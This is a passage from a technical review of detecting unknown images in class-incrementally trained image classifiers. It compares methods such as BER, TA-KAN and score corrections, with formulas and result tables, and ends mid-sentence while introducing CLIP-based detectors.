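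Nine of the detectors, including maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy, compute a score from the finished classifier. The other six need further training, which could cause more forgetting. To avoid this, Miao and colleagues freeze the classifier and, for scoring only, train a second final layer on the same features. The original classifier still assigns the labels and is the starting point for the next task, so the choice of detector never affects classification accuracy.

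In the main experiments, each learner trains on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, or on ImageNet-1K in ten tasks of 100 classes. After each task, the detector should accept test images from all the classes learned so far and reject images from six outside datasets. For CIFAR-100, the outside datasets are the same six as in OpenOOD. For ImageNet-1K, four contain objects, plants or animals from other classes, one contains handwritten digits, and one contains textures.

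The number of unknown test images grows in step with the number of known ones. If an outside dataset has $n$ images and there are $T$ tasks, the test after task $t$ uses

$$n_t = n \times \frac{t}{T}$$

of them. With CIFAR-10 as the outside dataset, for example, the test has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images after the first of ten tasks, and 10,000 of each after the last. The constant ratio makes average precision, which OpenCIL also reports, comparable between steps. AUROC and FPR95 would be comparable without it.

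The outside datasets stay unknown throughout, so OpenCIL tests whether a detector can keep rejecting the same images as the list of known classes grows. No image in the benchmark changes from unknown to known.

### Results by learner and number of tasks

These are the averages over all tasks, all six outside datasets and all detectors, including the one that Miao and colleagues propose:

| Learner | CIFAR-100: accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
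|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.1% | 70.3% | 83.9% | 44.4% | 65.9% | 90.3% |
| BiC | 61.7% | 69.2% | 81.9% | 49.6% | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| WA | 65.9% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 52.2% | 67.0% | 90.4% |
| FOSTER | 66.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 89.5% |

A detector that accepts 95% of known images would also accept about eight in ten unknown images for CIFAR-100 and nine in ten for ImageNet-1K, which is close to having no detector. The softmax score had an AUROC of about 80% for CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD and between 67% and 72% in OpenCIL. OpenOOD used a larger network, so learning in steps may not explain the whole difference. But Miao and colleagues also ran four detectors on a network trained on all the data at once, and these detectors did worse on the network trained in steps.

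On CIFAR-100, the two more accurate learners were also better at detection. On ImageNet-1K, WA was more accurate than BiC but had a lower AUROC. Four learners are too few to establish a pattern. Gupta and colleagues, whose comparison of 450 combinations comes next, describe OpenCIL as an early attempt that covers few approaches to continual learning.

Splitting the same classes into more tasks made detection worse in nearly every case. The table gives the average AUROC:

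| Learner | CIFAR-100: 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | ImageNet-1K: 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 71.8% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| BiC | 71.1% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| WA | 74.9% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 62.7% |
| FOSTER | 75.2% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |

Going from five tasks to 20 lowered results by 1.5 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-1K. A longer list of known classes can't explain this decline, because the classifier knows fewer CIFAR-100 classes on average over the sequence with 20 tasks (52.5) than with five (60).

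Within a sequence, AUROC fell quickly over the first few tasks and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling to the end. Miao and colleagues conclude that forgetting does more lasting damage to classification than to detection. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% with ten classes and 1% with 100, but an AUROC of 50% however many classes there are.

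### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

As shown earlier, adding one output to a frozen network can change the scores of old inputs. Training on tasks in sequence also causes a problem because the training data are very unbalanced. When a CIFAR-100 classifier learns its tenth task, it has about 22 stored images of each old class and 500 of each new one.

The network's confidence in older classes falls as it forgets them. In plots for iCaRL, test images from older classes often had lower confidence than images from the outside datasets. The outside images also had much higher confidence when the classifier assigned them to a new class than to an old one.

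A made-up example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose a detector uses the maximum logit and receives these 30 images:

| Images | Number | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Newest classes | 10 | 9 |
| Older classes | 10 | 5 |
| Unknown, labelled as a newest class | 5 | 7 |
| Unknown, labelled as an older class | 5 | 3 |

At a threshold of 4, the detector accepts every known image but also half of the unknown ones. At 8, it rejects every unknown image but also every image of an older class. At 6, it makes both errors, rejecting the older classes and accepting the unknown images that score 7. The AUROC is 75%, the average of 100% for images of the newest classes and 50% for those of the older ones.

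The detector could still separate all the known images from the unknown ones if it used a threshold of 8 for images labelled as a newest class and 4 for images labelled as an older one. It makes mistakes because the two groups of classes have scores on different scales, which a developer can correct without retraining the network. No such correction would help if the network had forgotten so much that images of older classes and unknown images labelled as older classes both scored 3.

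### Correcting the logits after training

He and Zhu (2022) proposed a correction of this kind two years before *OpenCIL*, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They studied systems that receive new images without labels. Such a system has to work out which images belong to new classes before it can learn from them, so it needs a detector before every task.

Their correction uses the length of each class's weight vector. Apart from a constant, the logit of class $c$ is the product of its weights $w_c$ and the features:

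$$f_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) = \lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert \cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the two vectors. After incremental training, new classes tend to have longer weight vectors than old ones, which raises their logits for known and unknown images alike. WA, one of the learners in OpenCIL, shortens the weights for this reason. He and Zhu leave the classifier alone and divide each logit by $\lVert w_c\rVert$ when they compute the score.

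In the example above, suppose the weight vectors have length 2 for the newest classes and 1 for the older ones. The known images then score 4.5 and 5, and the unknown images 3.5 and 3. A single threshold of 4 now separates the known images from the unknown ones.

He and Zhu then apply softmax and adjust the result for doubt within a task. They take the class with the highest probability, find the task it belongs to, and compute the entropy of the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of that task's $M$ classes. The final score is

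$$S(x) = \frac{\max_c p(c \mid x)}{H + \epsilon}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log_M p_i$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. (The printed formula for $H$ lacks the minus sign.) Suppose each task has five classes and two images have a top probability of 0.6. For one image, the other four classes of the task get 0.01 each, and the rest of the probability goes to other tasks. For the other image, those four classes get 0.08 each. The scores are 1.97 and 0.87. The reasoning is that an incremental classifier stays fairly good at telling apart classes it learned together, so doubt between them is a better sign of an unknown image than doubt between tasks.

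He and Zhu tested this on CIFAR-100, using the next task's classes as the unknown ones. The classifier learned from labels produced by clustering rather than by people. With 20 tasks, the average AUROC was 67.9% for the plain softmax score, 70.8% with only the weight correction, 71.2% with only the entropy adjustment and 75.4% with both. With five tasks, using both raised it from 68.1% to 72.9%. The larger gain with more tasks fits the explanation, since the bias has more steps to build up. But even with 20 tasks, FPR95 fell only from 85.5% to 79.3%.

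### Bi-directional Energy Regularization

Miao and colleagues' own method, Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER), trains the second final layer instead of adjusting the output of the first. It uses two kinds of mixed images, one for each error.

To stop the detector from accepting unknown images as new classes, BER needs examples of unknown images. It makes them by blending two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ from different new classes, pixel by pixel:

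$$\bar x = \beta x_i + (1-\beta) x_j$$

where $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of a bus and a lamp belongs to neither class, and its features probably lie somewhere between theirs. A loss then pushes the energy scores of real new-class images above a level $s_{\text{in}}$ and those of the blends below a level $s_{\text{out}}$:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; s_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{E}}(x))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; S_{\text{E}}(\bar x) - s_{\text{out}})^2\right]$$

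With $s_{\text{in}} = 10$ and $s_{\text{out}} = 4$, for instance, a new-class image that scores 8 adds 4 to the loss and one that scores 12 adds nothing, while a blend that scores 7 adds 9. (With the preprint's definition of energy, the signs in its printed formula would reward the opposite, high scores for blends and low ones for real images. The version here follows the stated purpose.)

To stop the detector from rejecting older classes, BER makes additional examples of them. It blends a stored old image $m$ with a new image $x$ and treats the result as an old one:

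$$\bar m = \lambda x + (1-\lambda) m, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; s_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{E}}(\bar m))^2\right]$$

This loss only raises scores. BER doesn't use old images to make artificial unknowns, because the stored images are the most typical of their classes. Training the model to give blends of them low scores would shrink the accepted region around each old class, and no examples from the edges of the class are stored to widen it again.

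Miao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.002. If $\lambda$ is the new image's share of the blend, the result is 99.8% old image and adds almost no variety. Most of the benefit would then come from raising the scores of the stored images themselves.

The second final layer trains on the ordinary classification loss plus 0.1 times the sum of $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$. At test time, the detector uses its energy score. Miao and colleagues tested the two losses separately on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the six outside datasets, the results were:

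| Losses | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain energy score) | 70.4% | 83.7% |
| $L_{\text{new}}$ only | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| $L_{\text{old}}$ only | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| Both | 74.2% | 78.9% |

The AUROC gains from the two losses add up almost exactly, as one would expect if the losses correct separate errors. The improvement varied a lot between datasets. FPR95 fell from 62.4% to 46.0% for handwritten digits, but only from 84.9% to 83.2% for CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much more like those of the known classes.

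In the main experiments, BER had the highest AUROC for all four learners on both datasets, leading the next best detector by 0.08 to 0.94 points. The second-place detector usually differed between comparisons. With the other task sizes, BER came first in only eight of 16 comparisons. On ImageNet-1K in 20 tasks with iCaRL, for example, ODIN reached 66.0% and BER 63.5%. The journal abstract calls the improvement substantial, which fits some of the gains over the plain energy score (0.3 to 3.8 points across all the task sizes) but not the lead over the best alternative. The remaining error is also large, with FPR95 at least 71.7% on CIFAR-100 and 82.7% on ImageNet-1K for every learner and task size.

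*Evolving from Unknown to Known* (2025) takes a similar approach. It adds artificial classes near the boundaries between known classes to widen the gaps between them, and adjusts the decision boundaries to account for the imbalance between old and new images.

### TA-KAN: narrower responses for older classes

BER relies on stored images of old classes, but Udayangani and colleagues address the same bias without storing any. Their method, TA-KAN, starts from a pretrained image transformer whose weights stay frozen. For each task, the system learns a few prompts, which are small sets of numbers that the transformer processes along with the image. Each prompt has a key, a vector trained to be close to the features of that task's images. At test time, the system compares a new image with all the keys to choose which prompts to use.

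The frozen transformer can't forget, but the final layer on top of it can, because all tasks share it. TA-KAN replaces the usual linear layer with one based on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Each curve is a sum of bell-shaped basis functions with evenly spaced centres $b_1, \dots, b_G$. If $z_p$ is the $p$-th feature and $s$ the spacing between centres, the logit of class $c$ is

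$$f_c(x) = \sum_p \sum_{i=1}^{G} W_{c,p,i}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(z_p-b_i)^2}{2(\alpha s)^2}\right)$$

The $W_{c,p,i}$ are learned weights, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the bell-shaped functions. With $\alpha = 1$, when a feature value is at one centre, that centre's function equals 1, the next one 0.61 and the one three steps away 0.01. Training on an image therefore hardly changes the weights for feature values far from that image's own. A linear layer instead has one weight per class for a feature's whole range, so changing it affects every image.

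The KAN layer made the classifier much more accurate but improved detection less. To find out why, Udayangani and colleagues trained a classifier on the first four of five tasks. They then measured detection separately for each learned task, treating only that task's classes as known. FPR95 was considerably higher for the older tasks, the same bias against older classes that Miao and colleagues found.

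TA-KAN therefore makes the bells narrower for older tasks. Of $N$ tasks, the $t$-th has the width

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1-\alpha_{\min})$$

With five tasks and the usual $\alpha_{\min}$ of 0.5, the widths are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The system knows the task during training, but at test time it uses the width of the task whose key best matches the image. An unknown image therefore gets the width of the task it most resembles, which is also the task whose classes it is most likely to be mistaken for.

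A narrower bell-shaped function separates nearby feature values more sharply. One unit from its centre, a function with $\alpha = 1$ has a value of 0.61, compared with 0.14 for one with $\alpha = 0.5$. Narrow functions for an old species therefore respond less to an unknown bird that differs slightly from it, but they also respond less to an unusual member of the species. For this reason, the newer tasks, where sharper separation is less necessary, keep wider functions.

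The final score also takes the prompts into account. Let $\Gamma(x)$ be the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and any key. The score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{MSP}}(x) \times \frac{\Gamma(x)+1}{2}$$

For example, if two images both have a softmax score of 0.9 but have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, their final scores are 0.81 and 0.54. An image scores highly only if it fits both a class and a task. The prompt keys replace the stored class means or examples that other detectors use, and there are far fewer keys than training images.

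### How well TA-KAN works

The unknown images in these tests come from the next task, so they show the same kind of thing as the known ones. In CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, the unknown classes are other bird species. ImageNet-R has 200 classes shown in styles such as cartoons, graffiti and origami. These tests don't include the digits and textures that make up part of OpenCIL's tests. The table gives FPR95 at the last evaluation in each sequence, averaged over three random class orders.

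| Dataset and tasks | Linear layer | KAN layer | KAN with He and Zhu's score | MORE | TA-KAN with guided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, 5 | 66.2% | 59.7% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 48.7% |
| CUB-200, 10 | 71.9% | 71.1% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 68.3% |
| CUB-200, 20 | 67.9% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-R, 5 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet-R, 10 | 45.7% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
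| ImageNet-R, 20 | 53.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 53.7% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet-R, 40 | 53.2% | 44.8% | 47.2% | 59.6% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 36.5% | 37.3% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 41.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 49.9% | 45.1% | 46.5% | 51.3% | 43.9% |

TA-KAN had the lowest FPR95 in eight of the ten rows. The much simpler score from He and Zhu was slightly better in the other two. MORE did worse in every row, although it was the only method in the table that stored images (1,000).

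The gains were largest on the birds, where Udayangani and colleagues report that TA-KAN reduced FPR95 by 12.57% on average compared with the KAN layer. This is a relative reduction. In absolute terms, FPR95 fell by 7.7 percentage points, from 63.5% to 55.8%. They attribute the smaller gains on ImageNet-R to the variety within its classes. A narrow function that separates similar birds well may also separate a cartoon of a dog from an origami dog.

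On ImageNet-R, the differences are also small compared with the effect of class order. With 20 tasks, the KAN layer's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 7.8 points over the three orders, while TA-KAN's advantage was 1.4 points. All methods used the same orders, so the comparison is more reliable than the standard deviation suggests, but there were only three trials.

Some of TA-KAN's advantage over the plain KAN layer depends on using the softmax score for the plain layer. With the energy score, the plain layer had an FPR95 of 40.0%, 40.6% and 42.5% on ImageNet-R with 5, 10 and 20 tasks, practically the same as TA-KAN with its guided score, and its AUROC was higher in all three cases. On the birds with 10 tasks, the plain layer with the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 57.0%, more than 11 points better than TA-KAN. On the birds with 5 and 20 tasks, however, TA-KAN beat the plain layer with every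 score tested. A developer with a KAN layer should probably try another score before changing the layer.

The ablations on the birds separate the effects of the widths and the guided score. These are averages over the three task settings:

| Final layer and score | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.7% | 78.8% | 68.0% |
| Ordinary network with as many parameters as the KAN | 77.5% | 71.2% | 54.8% |
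| KAN | 63.5% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| KAN, narrow functions for every task | 60.1% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| KAN, widths learned in training | 64.7% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| KAN with guided score | 58.5% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| TA-KAN | 58.0% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| TA-KAN with guided score | 55.8% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

The additional parameters don't explain the gain, since an ordinary network of the same size did worse than the linear layer. Using narrow functions for every task lowered accuracy by more than two points, while TA-KAN lost less than half a point and detected unknown birds better. Learned widths didn't help, and Udayangani and colleagues think this is because such widths fit the known classes too closely.

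The guided score and the age-dependent widths each lowered FPR95 by about five points, but together they lowered it by less than eight, so their effects overlap. The widths help mostly late in a sequence. Averaged over all evaluations instead of only the last, they reduced FPR95 only from 56.0% to 55.2%. This fits their purpose, because no class is very old early in a sequence.

The guided score doesn't suit every detector. Multiplying the energy score by the same factor raised TA-KAN's FPR95 on ImageNet-R with 20 tasks from 45.4% to 56.8%. In one test on the birds, the guided score had an AUROC of 86.2%, compared with 57.2% for a nearest-neighbour detector with a buffer of 1,000 images, but the softmax score alone was nearly as good at 85.7%.

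High classification accuracy didn't ensure good detection. On 20 tasks of bird images, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean, as NNO does, had the highest accuracy, 81.4%. But when it used its own similarity score to detect unknown images, it accepted 76.4% of them as known, more than any other method.

The pretrained transformer seems to matter more than any of these corrections. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, He and Zhu's score had an AUROC of 75.4% in their own experiments and 87.3% with the transformer and KAN layer. The two studies also differ in how they labelled the training data and averaged the results, so the comparison is rough. Some of the "unknown" classes may also have been in the transformer's pretraining data, since many transformers are pretrained on ImageNet and ImageNet-R consists of ImageNet classes in unusual styles.

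TA-KAN adds about 0.5% to the computation time for each image. The developer needs to know the total number of tasks, $N$, in advance because the widths depend on it. Udayangani and colleagues suggest giving any task beyond that number a width of 1. In a classifier that keeps growing, all the additional tasks would then have the same width however old they became. Narrowing a task's functions afterwards would change its logits, and without stored images the developer couldn't retrain the weights to match.

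For deployment, Udayangani and colleagues suggest estimating a threshold from the current task's data, or from a small validation set if there is one. If any bias remains, a threshold from the current task will be too strict for older classes. In the earlier example with 30 images, a developer using only images of the newest classes might choose a threshold of 8, and the detector would reject every image of an older class.

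## A comparison of 450 combinations of incremental learning and detection

A developer who keeps all the old training images can retrain on everything whenever a new class arrives, which should avoid the bias against older classes. Gupta and colleagues measured how well this works for detection and compared it with 15 ways of learning classes in steps. Full retraining gave an AUROC of about 74% regardless of how many tasks they divided the classes into. With a small replay buffer instead, AUROC fell from 67% with five tasks to 64% with twenty.

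### Learners, detectors and unknown classes

The benchmark pairs each of 15 incremental learners with each of 14 detectors, which makes 210 combinations. Gupta and colleagues then trained six of the learners in three further ways meant to improve detection and applied the 14 detectors to each result, which adds 252 combinations. The six learners include iCaRL, BiC, LwF and simple replay, which mixes stored images into the training data. ER-ACE is a replay method designed to limit sudden changes in the features of old classes. DynamicER adds new features for each task and leaves the old ones unchanged.

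All the experiments use a small network, ResNet-32, and CIFAR-100 divided into 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks. The replay buffer holds 2,000 images. Gupta and colleagues ran each experiment with three class orders.

After each task, the classes of all later tasks count as unknown. With ten tasks, there are 10 known and 90 unknown classes after the first task, 90 known and 10 unknown after the ninth, and no unknown classes after the tenth. Every class outside the first task therefore changes from unknown to known during the test, which never happens in OpenCIL. The unknown classes can also be very similar to the known ones. CIFAR-100 has several kinds of tree, for example, so a network may have learned oaks while maples are still unknown.

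### Full retraining as a baseline

The baseline, called Cumulative, keeps training the existing network on all the images seen so far. This takes a lot of computation. If each round goes through its data 200 times, as the benchmark's standard settings specify, Cumulative with 20 tasks processes 10.5 times as many images as a single training run on all 100 classes.

After the last task, Cumulative classified about 70% of test images correctly at all three splits. The best incremental learner, BiC, averaged 46%. Even Cumulative lost an average of 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks as later ones arrived. It still had all the old images, so the loss probably came from having more classes to confuse. Some of the accuracy loss recorded as forgetting in the other learners probably has the same cause.

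For the maximum softmax probability, Gupta and colleagues list the AUROC after each special form of training, with the change from ordinary training in brackets. Subtracting the change gives the ordinary result. For Cumulative with five tasks, all three subtractions give 74.12 (75.97 − 1.85, 76.69 − 2.57 and 76.37 − 2.25). The three results also match for replay at every split. This table shows accuracy averaged over all steps and lists the learners in order of their accuracy with ten tasks.

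| Learner | Accuracy: 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | AUROC: 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 74.6% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| BiC | 64.0% | 62.0% | 59.4% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| DynamicER | 61.7% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| iCaRL | 62.9% | 57.7% | 49.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| ER-ACE | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
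| Replay | 55.9% | 54.4% | 53.8% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 53.7% | 45.6% | 35.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

### More classes or less data?

Detection could get worse during a sequence because the number of known classes grows or because the old data are gone. At each step, Cumulative and replay have the same known and unknown classes, so the number of classes can't explain the gap between them. The gap averages 6.9 points with five tasks, 9.7 with ten and 10.6 with twenty. These averages include the step after the first task, when there are no old images to lose and the two learners should do equally well. Leaving out that step raises the gaps to about 9.2, 10.9 and 11.1 points.

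The average number of known classes over the evaluations is 50 at every split, so the steady 74% can't show whether a longer list of classes does harm when the developer keeps the data. If the AUROC of full retraining fell by 0.12 points with each added class, from 79.4% with 5 classes to 68.6% with 95, the average would still be 74% for 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

The experiments for *MOS* suggest that the number of known classes does affect detection. The softmax score became much worse at detection as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, even though every class had 700 training images throughout.

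The gap between Cumulative and replay has more than one possible cause. When the replay learner reaches the ninth of ten tasks, it has 25 stored images of each old class and 500 of each new one, so its data are unbalanced as well as scarce. Cumulative also gets much more training. By the end of that task, it has trained on the first task's images 1,800 times, while replay has trained on most of them only 200 times.

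A cleaner experiment would keep one group of classes unknown throughout and report AUROC at each step instead of the average. It could compare full retraining with retraining on 25 images of every class, old and new. The difference would show the effect of scarce data, and any further loss with ordinary replay would come from the imbalance or from learning in steps.

Some of the loss may be only a matter of scale. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, tested this by correcting the scores without retraining. They compute a separate energy for each task and shift it by a constant:

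$$E_t(x) = \log\sum_{c \in Y_t} e^{f_c(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \max_t\,\big(E_t(x) + \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the set of classes in task $t$, $\mu_t$ is the average of $E_t$ over stored images of that task, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the same average for the newest task. Suppose the averages are 6 for the first task and 18 for the newest. An image from the first task with an energy of 6 for that task then scores 18. Before the correction, an unknown image with energies of 1 for the first task and 8 for the newest scored higher than the known image, but now it scores 13. The correction fails if the unknown image has an energy of 6 for the first task, because it then also scores 18.

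A variant that also adjusts the spread of the scores raised average AUROC by 3.1 points over five learners and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The effect varied a lot between learners. On CIFAR-100, the simple shift improved BiC from 65.6% to 68.4% but made almost no difference to WA, which already adjusts its output weights. On ImageNet-1K in 100 tasks, it improved BiC from 59.2% to 65.2% but lowered WA from 70.1% to 65.7%. ElAraby and colleagues call WA's 4.4-point loss marginal, which understates it.

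They also found that adding classes brings unknown images closer to known ones in feature space, an effect they call manifold crowding. In a CIFAR-10 sequence, the median distance from an unknown image to the nearest known one fell from 2.20 to 1.59, although the features of old classes had hardly moved. Some of this drop is expected, because adding known images can only shorten the distance to the nearest one. But it is still a problem for a detector that relies on distance, and shifting the scores did not solve it. When they applied the same kind of correction to distances, AUROC fell by 0.8 points.

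### Why simple scores were the most reliable

With ten tasks, the most reliable detectors across the learners were maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. All four use only the current network's outputs. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax were much worse with almost every learner.

The likely reason is how the statistics are updated. For Mahalanobis distance, the benchmark follows a procedure from Lee and colleagues, which adds a mean for each new class and averages the class's covariance into the shared one. This update is exact if the classes are the same size and the features stay fixed. Lee and colleagues designed it for a network that has finished training, but in the benchmark the network keeps changing. After the ninth of ten tasks, 80 of the 90 class means and eight ninths of the shared covariance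 come from earlier versions of the network.

Other detectors have the opposite problem, because their settings suit the current network but don't account for the older classes. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant. The benchmark fits the cap and the constant to the current task and overwrites the old values. In OpenMax, each new class also adds a coordinate to every old class mean, and the developer needs old images to compute it.

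ElAraby and colleagues also found Mahalanobis distance weak, although their unknown images came from outside datasets. On CIFAR-100 with iCaRL, BiC, WA and a replay method called DER, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 57.7% to 62.3%, compared with 61.5% to 69.8% for the softmax score and 58.1% to 71.9% for energy. Using the network's current outputs instead of stored statistics doesn't guarantee good results, since ASH, which removes most activations before computing the logits, scored only 46.4% to 59.0%.

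Mahalanobis distance was the main exception in the benchmark. It did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12% higher than with full retraining. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training based on class templates suits distance-based detectors, since iCaRL itself labels an image by finding the nearest class mean. iCaRL also forgot the least of the 15 learners, 11.3 points on average, so its statistics for old classes may have stayed more accurate.

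The comparison may also be unfair to full retraining. If the Cumulative runs followed the general calibration procedure, they kept the old class means even though the images needed to recompute them were available. A team that retrains on everything would recompute all the means. ElAraby and colleagues also did not find the advantage of iCaRL. In their experiments, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 57.7% with iCaRL and 62.3% with BiC.

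A developer who wants to use stored statistics could keep the features from changing by protecting the weights for each task, as HAT does, or by freezing the network. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2026) use a frozen network in *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse*. In a well-trained network, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around the class mean, a pattern called neural collapse, but forgetting prevents this when classes arrive in sequence. Their method calculates a transformation of a pretrained network's features that produces the pattern without training. They report better detection and classification than earlier methods.

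### Accuracy is a poor guide to detection

DynamicER was more accurate than LwF at every split but worse at detecting new classes. With 20 tasks, its average accuracy was 58.1%, against 35.6% for LwF, while its AUROC was 54.0%, against 56.7%. An incremental classifier can therefore be among the most accurate and still detect new classes little better than chance. Simple replay was less accurate than BiC at every split but had a slightly higher AUROC with 10 and 20 tasks.

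Across the six incremental learners in the table, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC with ten tasks is only about 0.13. Six learners are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer can't choose among them by accuracy alone. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, reports that accuracy can also fail to predict detection performance when the classes are fixed.

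Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. The evidence clearly shows that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes mostly from full retraining, which was far ahead on both measures, and from very weak learners such as EWC, which did badly on both.

ElAraby and colleagues looked for a reason by measuring how much each learner's features changed during a CIFAR-10 sequence. This change had a correlation of 0.88 with forgetting in classification, but its correlation with the loss in detection was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. With so few learners, this result doesn't rule out a moderate link, but it fits their view that classification depends on the order of the logits, while detection also depends on their size.

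### The accuracy cost of training for detection

The benchmark includes three ways of training a network to detect unknown classes better. LogitNorm normalises the logits during training, so the network can't reduce its loss by making them larger. Outlier exposure uses 300,000 auxiliary images from the TinyImages collection. PixMix blends the training images with pictures of fractals. The table shows how each method changed average accuracy (before the slash) and the AUROC of the softmax score (after the slash) with ten tasks, in percentage points.

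| Learner | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | +0.1 / +1.4 | −3.7 / +2.4 | +1.0 / +2.0 |
| Replay | +2.4 / +3.7 | −0.3 / +6.9 | +2.1 / +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | 0.0 / +0.6 | −6.5 / +0.6 | −2.1 / +0.3 |
| BiC | −24.3 / +2.2 | −6.2 / +7.4 | +1.2 / +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −16.5 / −0.4 | −32.8 / −7.6 | +4.3 / +3.0 |
| LwF | −3.1 / −0.8 | −19.3 / −2.0 | +1.7 / +3.0 |
| DynamicER | +0.1 / +0.6 | +6.9 / +2.5 | +4.4 / +1.6 |
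| Average of the six incremental learners | −6.9 / +1.0 | −9.7 / +1.3 | +1.9 / +2.4 |

PixMix is the safest of the three methods of training for detection. It improved detection for all six incremental learners and accuracy for five of them. The other two methods generally reduced accuracy, although Gupta and colleagues write that this is true of training for detection in general. PixMix also raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 5 to 10 points, but the simple scores remained the strongest.

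Outlier exposure had the largest benefits and the largest drawbacks. Combined with simple replay, it closed about 70% of the AUROC gap to ordinary full retraining and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But it needs 300,000 auxiliary images, six times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. The method therefore makes little sense for a developer who discarded the old images to save space, though it could help one who had to delete them for privacy reasons and can use public images as outliers.

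The same method cut iCaRL's accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9%. LwF also did badly, but it trained with a tenth of the usual learning rate in this combination, which may account for part of the drop. LogitNorm's worst result was with BiC. BiC corrects the relative size of old and new logits after training, while LogitNorm removes the effect of the logits' overall size during training, so the two may interfere. A developer should test the exact combination before using either LogitNorm or outlier exposure.

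### How far the results apply

CIFAR-100 has tiny images and 500 training examples for every class. The benchmark adds between 5 and 20 classes at a time, and no two tasks share a class. In practice, a developer might add a single class with 30 photographs or split an existing class, and the benchmark covers neither case.

The good results for simple scores seem to extend to larger images. When ElAraby and colleagues divided ImageNet-1K into 100 tasks, energy had the highest AUROC of the uncorrected detectors with all three learners they tested. The softmax score was between 1.5 and 7.8 points lower, so energy may be the better default when there are many classes.

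A larger network doesn't necessarily improve detection. With a pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, ElAraby and colleagues measured AUROCs of 60.9% to 65.6% for the energy score across four learners, no better than with the small ResNet-32. Udayangani and colleagues got much better results with a transformer whose weights stayed frozen, although they tested only the next task's classes as unknown. Freezing the network may therefore matter more than its size.

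The averages can also hide failure on some classes. In one CIFAR-10 sequence with iCaRL, accuracy on the first task's classes stayed high while the AUROC of energy for those classes fell by 35 points. Gupta and colleagues average over all known classes and all steps, so their results don't show whether any individual class had a similar drop. They plan to release their code once the *International Journal of Computer Vision* accepts the paper, and other researchers could then calculate the results for each class.

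## CLIP-based detectors: known classes listed as text

A frozen network avoids many of the problems above because its features stay the same when the list of classes grows. With CLIP, which Long and colleagues used to grade unknown images, a developer can also add a class by writing its name, without training the network.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. One part of the network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training brought the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushed other pairs apart. To build a classifier, the developer puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" and computes its vector $u_c$. For an image with the vector $h(x)$, the similarity to class $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two:

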